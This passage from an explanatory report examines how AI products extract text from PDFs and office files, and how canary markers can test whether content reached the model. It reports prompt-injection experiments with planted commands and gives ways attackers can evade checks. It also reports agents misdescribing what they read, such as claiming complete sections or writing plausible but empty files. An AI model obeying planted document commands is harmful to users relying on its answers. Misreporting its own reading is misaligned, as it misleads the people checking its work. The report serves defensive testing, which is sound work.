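A simpler proposal is to discard the extracted text and give the model only page images. Hidden text and false character tables then cannot directly enter the model's input. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest defence against their attacks if a product applies it consistently.

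If a model is going to read the document anyway, an image of a page may take up less of its input than the page's text. Li's estimate that a vision model costs about 100 times as much as an extractor doesn't cover this case, because it compares two ways of producing text. Google's *Media resolution* gives 560 tokens for a PDF page at Gemini's default setting, while Anthropic estimates 1,500 to 3,000 tokens for a page's text. The comparison is rough because the companies count tokens differently. Drawing the pages still takes time, and a search index still needs text.

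Accuracy is a bigger concern, because vision models can misread or silently correct words. How much accuracy is lost also depends on the question. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, gave six fairly small models the same 191 documents as text and as page images. On ordinary questions, every model kept at least 93% of its text score when reading images. On questions that required combining two passages, four models kept at least 97%, GPT-5-nano kept 89% and Qwen3-VL-8B kept only 62%. The office manager's questions can also require combining passages, since the payment rule and the deadline for rejecting a delivery are in different parts of the valve agreement.

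The same experiment tested visible commands planted in the documents, which remain visible in page images. Models obeyed them less often in images, but the reduction varied. Qwen's rate of adding a line the attacker wanted fell from 74% to 5%, while its rate of replacing the whole answer fell only from 99% to 78%. Larger type and sharper images made the replacement command more effective, so settings that help a model read a footnote can also help it read an attacker's command.

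A developer may also find it hard to remove the text layer. OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs include it with the page images, and OpenAI's setting for image detail doesn't remove it. Google's table lists "Native Text" with the image at the low, medium and high settings but not at the default, so a developer who chooses one of those settings might add the text layer without realising it. The default may not always have excluded it, because Liu and Ming found 12 gaps through Gemini's API in March. The safest method is to convert the pages to images before sending them.

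In a chat product, the company makes that choice, and it can depend on the length of the file. In Liu and Ming's tests, Gemini's web chat was fooled by none of the 25 gaps in shorter documents but by 21 of them at 120 pages, and it didn't notify the user of any change. The 21 were all three semantic overrides, all 11 kinds of hidden text, one of the three reading-order gaps and six of the eight font gaps. Someone who had tested it only on short contracts could reasonably, but wrongly, have trusted it with a long one.

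Anthropic publishes the Claude app's 100-page limit for reading visual elements, so a user can split a longer file. But an attacker who knows the limit can add pages to push a file past it, for example by attaching a long appendix to a contract, which wouldn't look strange.

The companies that send both text and images already have two readings to compare. Comparing them would keep the advantages of text, such as exact digits and easy searching, and could expose a false character table. The companies would still need rules for deciding which reading to trust when the two differ.

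### What attackers can still do

An attacker who knows how a check works can target its weak points. Software may read text that is too small or faint for a person to notice. In one of Li's tests, tiny text got past Prism's rules and past a version of the oracle that read the rendered PDF's text instead of its image. Li hasn't yet tested the image-reading version on such text.

The vision model in a render oracle reads whatever is on the page, including any visible text meant to influence how it transcribes the rest. Li leaves this risk to future work. Attackers also benefit from repeated attempts. When Liu, Xu and colleagues allowed several wordings of a command, page images lost most of their advantage for Qwen and Gemini on two of the three kinds of command, though not for GPT-5-nano.

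An attacker could also send a company many harmless files with odd fonts or unusual layouts, causing so many false alarms that staff ignore the warnings or switch them off.

An attacker can also leave the text visible but easy to miss. If the supplier puts an unfavourable term in ordinary type on page 90 of an appendix, the extracted text and the page image both contain it, so the comparison correctly finds no difference. The workshop may still sign without having read the term.

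## Testing an unseen ingestion path with planted markers

Most people who use AI products never see the text extracted from their documents, so they can't compare it with the original page. They can still test the ingestion path by putting a unique string, called a *canary* or marker, into a document, uploading it, and asking a question that the model can answer only if it received the string.

### Where to put the markers

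Extractors tend to lose whole kinds of content, such as every footer, so a useful test document has a different marker in each kind. Li measured the Office extractors this way and could search their output for the markers, but someone testing a finished product has to ask the model about them instead.

| Place | Likely cause if the marker is missing |
|---|---|
| Middle of the main text | The software removed part of the text, or a search did not return it |
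| Footer or footnote | The extractor reads only the main text, or a clean-up filter deleted it |
| Table cell | The extractor skipped the table |
| Picture | The model received only text |
| Last page | A length limit cut off the end |
| Speaker notes or hidden text | None: a person would not see this marker either |

The markers should look like ordinary text. A code such as "KD-4817" on its own line is only 29% letters, so the clean-up rules in Bertaglia and colleagues' system would score it zero, although they keep most normal sentences. An invented detail works better, such as "Return empty pallets to the Copper Lantern depot." If the office manager picks "Copper" and "Lantern" at random from a list of 10,000 words, a model has a one in 100 million chance of guessing both. The question "Where do empty pallets go?" can then test for the marker without revealing the answer.

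### Reading the results

If the model answers "Copper Lantern", the planted sentence almost certainly reached it. The machine learning conference ICML used this kind of evidence in 2026 to find reviewers who had used AI after agreeing not to. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid an instruction in each submitted PDF to include two phrases in the review, chosen at random from 170,000. The chance of picking any given pair is less than one in ten billion. The organisers found 795 reviews that broke the agreement, written by 506 people, and checked each one by hand. They put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

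A review without the phrases proved much less. In tests before the deadline, the instruction worked more than 80% of the time with most models, and the success rate may have depended on how the model read the PDF. A reviewer could also have found the instruction or removed the phrases. Asking the model a direct question is more reliable because the model doesn't have to follow a hidden instruction.

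If a marker comes back changed, something altered the text between the file and the answer. "Copper Lantem" in place of "Copper Lantern" suggests character recognition, which can confuse "rn" with "m". If the test table lists one depot for pallets and another for crates, and the model swaps them, the words reached the model but the table probably lost its structure. The model can also make these mistakes itself, so the question is worth repeating in a new session.

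A missing marker is the hardest result to interpret, because the model may have received the sentence and overlooked it. Pasting the sentence into a new chat is a useful control. If the model can answer from the pasted text but not from the file, the ingestion path is the likely cause.

In a system that uses search, getting a marker back doesn't show that other questions would retrieve the text they need, because a question about pallets makes the system look for the sentence about pallets. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes an audit that plants documents to find out whether a provider trains on users' private files. The auditors write questions to match the planted documents and don't assume that other people's questions would retrieve them. The workshop could therefore get the right answer about pallets and still not get the footnote when it asks about payment. To test that, the office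 manager could put the marker in the footnote and ask her usual question about payment.

### Identifying the extractor

The changed and missing markers can also help identify the extractor. Liu and Ming built a four-page PDF from four of their 25 extraction gaps. One page has a false character table, one has three columns stored in a misleading order, and two have fonts with missing information. Each of the 16 PDF programs and tools they tested extracted a different text from it. Four pages can be enough because even two possible outputs per page would give 16 combinations.

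They then tested seven PDF loaders in LangChain, a popular framework for building AI applications, using only two one-page files: the page with three hidden characters after "LARK-27" and the "ABC" page with misordered glyph names.

| LangChain loader | Output for "LARK-27" | Output for "ABC" |
|---|---|---|
| PyPDF | LARK-27XQ9 | The names of the three glyphs |
| PyMuPDF | LARK-27XQ9 | CAB |
| PyPDFium2 | LARK-27XQ9 | ABC |
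| PDFMiner | LARK-27XQ9 | ABC |
| Docling | XQ9LARK-27 | The names of the three glyphs |
| OpenDataLoader | LARK-27 | Nothing |
| Unstructured | LARK-27X | ABC |

Liu and Ming report that the two files distinguish all 21 pairs of loaders. But the shortened outputs they publish are identical for PyPDFium2 and PDFMiner, so either the full outputs of those two loaders differ, or the files distinguish only 20 pairs.

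The researchers in these experiments knew which extractors they were testing, but an auditor of a commercial product can only compare its output with the patterns of known extractors, and the product's extractor may not be among them. The product may also clean up the text, split it, or fall back on optical character recognition, which can change a pattern or make two extractors look alike.

The product's description of its own work isn't always reliable either. In one case, Kimi's web chat displayed a step that used the PyPDF2 library, but its final answer was inconsistent with that step. The vendor's name isn't enough to identify the extractor, since Adobe's desktop program and its online extraction service have different gaps. Liu and Ming therefore treat a match as evidence of how a path behaves, or of an extractor's family, but not of the exact program and version. That is enough for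 the office manager, who only needs to know that footnotes go missing.

### How many markers are enough

Suppose the path loses a random tenth of the passages in a document. Each marker then has a 0.9 chance of surviving. If someone places k markers independently, the chance that they all survive, so that the test shows nothing wrong, is:

0.9ᵏ

With 10 markers this is 35%. With 29 it is 4.7%, so the test has about a 95% chance of revealing the loss. More generally, if the path loses a share f of the passages, a 95% chance requires:

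k ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f)

| Share of passages lost | Markers needed |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Cloud storage auditors use the same kind of calculation to decide how many randomly chosen pieces of a file to check, as *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) describes.

A few markers are enough to detect a large loss. Bryan's longest document lost about 81% of its text, and three markers placed at random would have had a 99% chance of revealing it.

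The formula is much less reassuring when the loss is small or follows a pattern. If the path drops only the last page of a 100-page contract, 29 randomly placed markers have about a 25% chance of revealing the loss, because the chance that they all miss that page is 0.99²⁹, or about 75%. If all 29 are in the first 50 pages, they cannot reveal it. A single marker on the last page would catch the loss every time.

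Markers in the same kind of place also tend to survive or disappear together. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) tested several ways of hiding identifiers in text and found that each processing step either preserved or destroyed all markers of a given type in a file. Similarly, an extractor that ignores footers will lose all 29 markers if they are in footers, and none if they are in the main text. Putting one marker in each kind of place is therefore usually more informative than putting 29 in the same kind of place.

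No practical number of markers will reliably reveal one changed digit. In a contract of 250,000 characters, 29 markers of 15 characters each cover 0.17% of the text, so a single character misread at random has only a 0.17% chance of being in a marker. Someone who deliberately changes "five days" to "fifteen days" has no reason to touch the markers.

Storage auditors can prevent that kind of selective damage. *Cloud Data Auditing Using Proofs of Retrievability* (2017) describes one method, in which the owner encrypts the file and inserts random blocks called sentinels. The server can't distinguish the sentinels from the encrypted data, so it can't damage the data while sparing them. This method doesn't work for a contract that a model has to read, because anyone who wants to alter the text can read it too.

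### Three simpler checks

The quickest check is to ask a question that the model can answer only from the end of the document, and Bryan recommends starting every review with one. This detects whether the document was cut off at a fixed length, but not whether software removed text from the middle, as OpenRouter's shortening option does. The question should ask for a specific detail, since many contracts end with similar standard sentences that a model could guess. An agent that opens files in pieces may fetch the last piece just to answer the question, then write its review without reading the rest.

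A tester can also ask the model for the exact sentence that supports its answer and have a program search for that sentence in the original. The program needs a trusted copy of the visible text, because a corrupted quote would match text produced by the same faulty extractor.

Even with a trusted copy, the program can miss that an exception has been lost. "Payment is due in 30 days" exactly matches part of the sentence "Payment is due in 30 days unless the goods are rejected," so the program should accept only matches to whole sentences.

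If the text is public, a matching quotation also doesn't prove that the model read the file. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that commercial models reproduced long passages of published books almost word for word from memory. This matters much more for a well-known law or standard than for a private contract.

If a model reads a whole document back and the result differs from the original, the document may not have been corrupted on the way in, because models make copying errors of their own. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several leading models on repeating long strings made of two symbols and on converting lists of 200 to 500 data points into a programming format. Every model, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed on a substantial fraction of the inputs, even though the inputs all fitted easily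 in the context window. On longer inputs, accuracy often fell well below 50%.

Wen and colleagues think a model keeps its place partly by finding where the last few symbols it wrote appear in the input, then copying what comes next. If the same few symbols appear in several places, the model can continue from the wrong one. Their results fit this explanation, because accuracy fell as the strings became more repetitive.

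The strings were chosen to be difficult, and newer models may do better. Ordinary prose is much less repetitive than these strings, and Gemini copied it almost perfectly in the DAISY Consortium's tests. But a price list with hundreds of similar rows is closer to the strings that caused trouble.

A model may also correct what it copies, as when Gemini changed "theme" to "them". Instructions may not fully prevent this. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three models made personal stories more uniform when rewriting them, and instructions to preserve the author's voice reduced the effect by only 32%. Rewriting gives a model more freedom than copying does, so the evidence is indirect.

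If a model repeats a private document exactly, that is strong evidence that the text reached it, but a mismatch could come from either the ingestion path or the model.

### When a model describes what it read

Asking the model whether it received the whole document is much weaker than any of these checks. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Cursor-interpreted vs Raw* compares how models in the coding tool Cursor described web content with what Cursor saved to disk. One saved page stopped at reference 14 of 252, but the model described a complete reference section. Another stopped in the middle of a word, and the model reported that all the sections on syntax were present. Agent Ecosystem Testing's explanation is that the partial text was coherent, so nothing in it looked unfinished.

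A model may also notice that something is missing but give the wrong reason. According to *Platform Comparisons*, from the same project, Claude blamed missing web content on scripts that had not run, when the cause was a limit of about 20,700 characters.

Asking an agent to save what it read as a file may not help. *Friction Note* reports that agents in the coding tool Windsurf tended to write files of a plausible size in the right location, but with no meaningful text.

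A model's answer can show that a particular detail arrived, if the model couldn't have guessed it or known it already. It can't show that the whole file arrived, because a model that received only part of it can't see the rest. It also can't show the exact spelling in the source, because the model may have tidied it.

A developer should look at the text directly where the product allows it. Of the six services in *Platform Comparisons*, only Anthropic's web-fetching tool included the raw result in its response.

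### What a passed test covers

A passed test applies only to the route, file type and length tested, on the day of the test. Gemini's web chat, for example, could have passed at 80 pages and failed at 120. In *Platform Comparisons*, Windsurf's agents often read a web document completely if the tool had divided it into fewer than about 14 pieces, but only sampled it if there were 50 or more. Cursor chose between several ways of fetching a page, so two tests on the same day could give different results. One method cut the text at about 28 KB, another cut it at about 72 KB, and a third returned 245 KB with no apparent limit.

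The office manager can use the following procedure:

1. Make a test copy of a typical document, with the same format and length as the real ones.
2. Add a different invented detail to each kind of place that matters, including the last page. Keep the list of answers in a separate file.
3. Upload the copy by the usual route in a new session. Ask about each detail separately, and about one that isn't in the document. If the model invents an answer to that question, its other answers need more caution.
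4. Check the answers against the list with a text search, because it is easy to overlook one wrong character.
5. Repeat each failed question in a new session, then paste the relevant sentence into the chat as a control.
6. Record the date, product, model, route, file type, length and results. Repeat the test after an update, or when the real documents become longer.

If the footnote detail is missing, she can save the document as a PDF or paste its text into the chat, then repeat the test, since the new route may lose something else. Even if the test succeeds, figures in the real contract may be corrupted, so she should compare any price or deadline she relies on with the original page.
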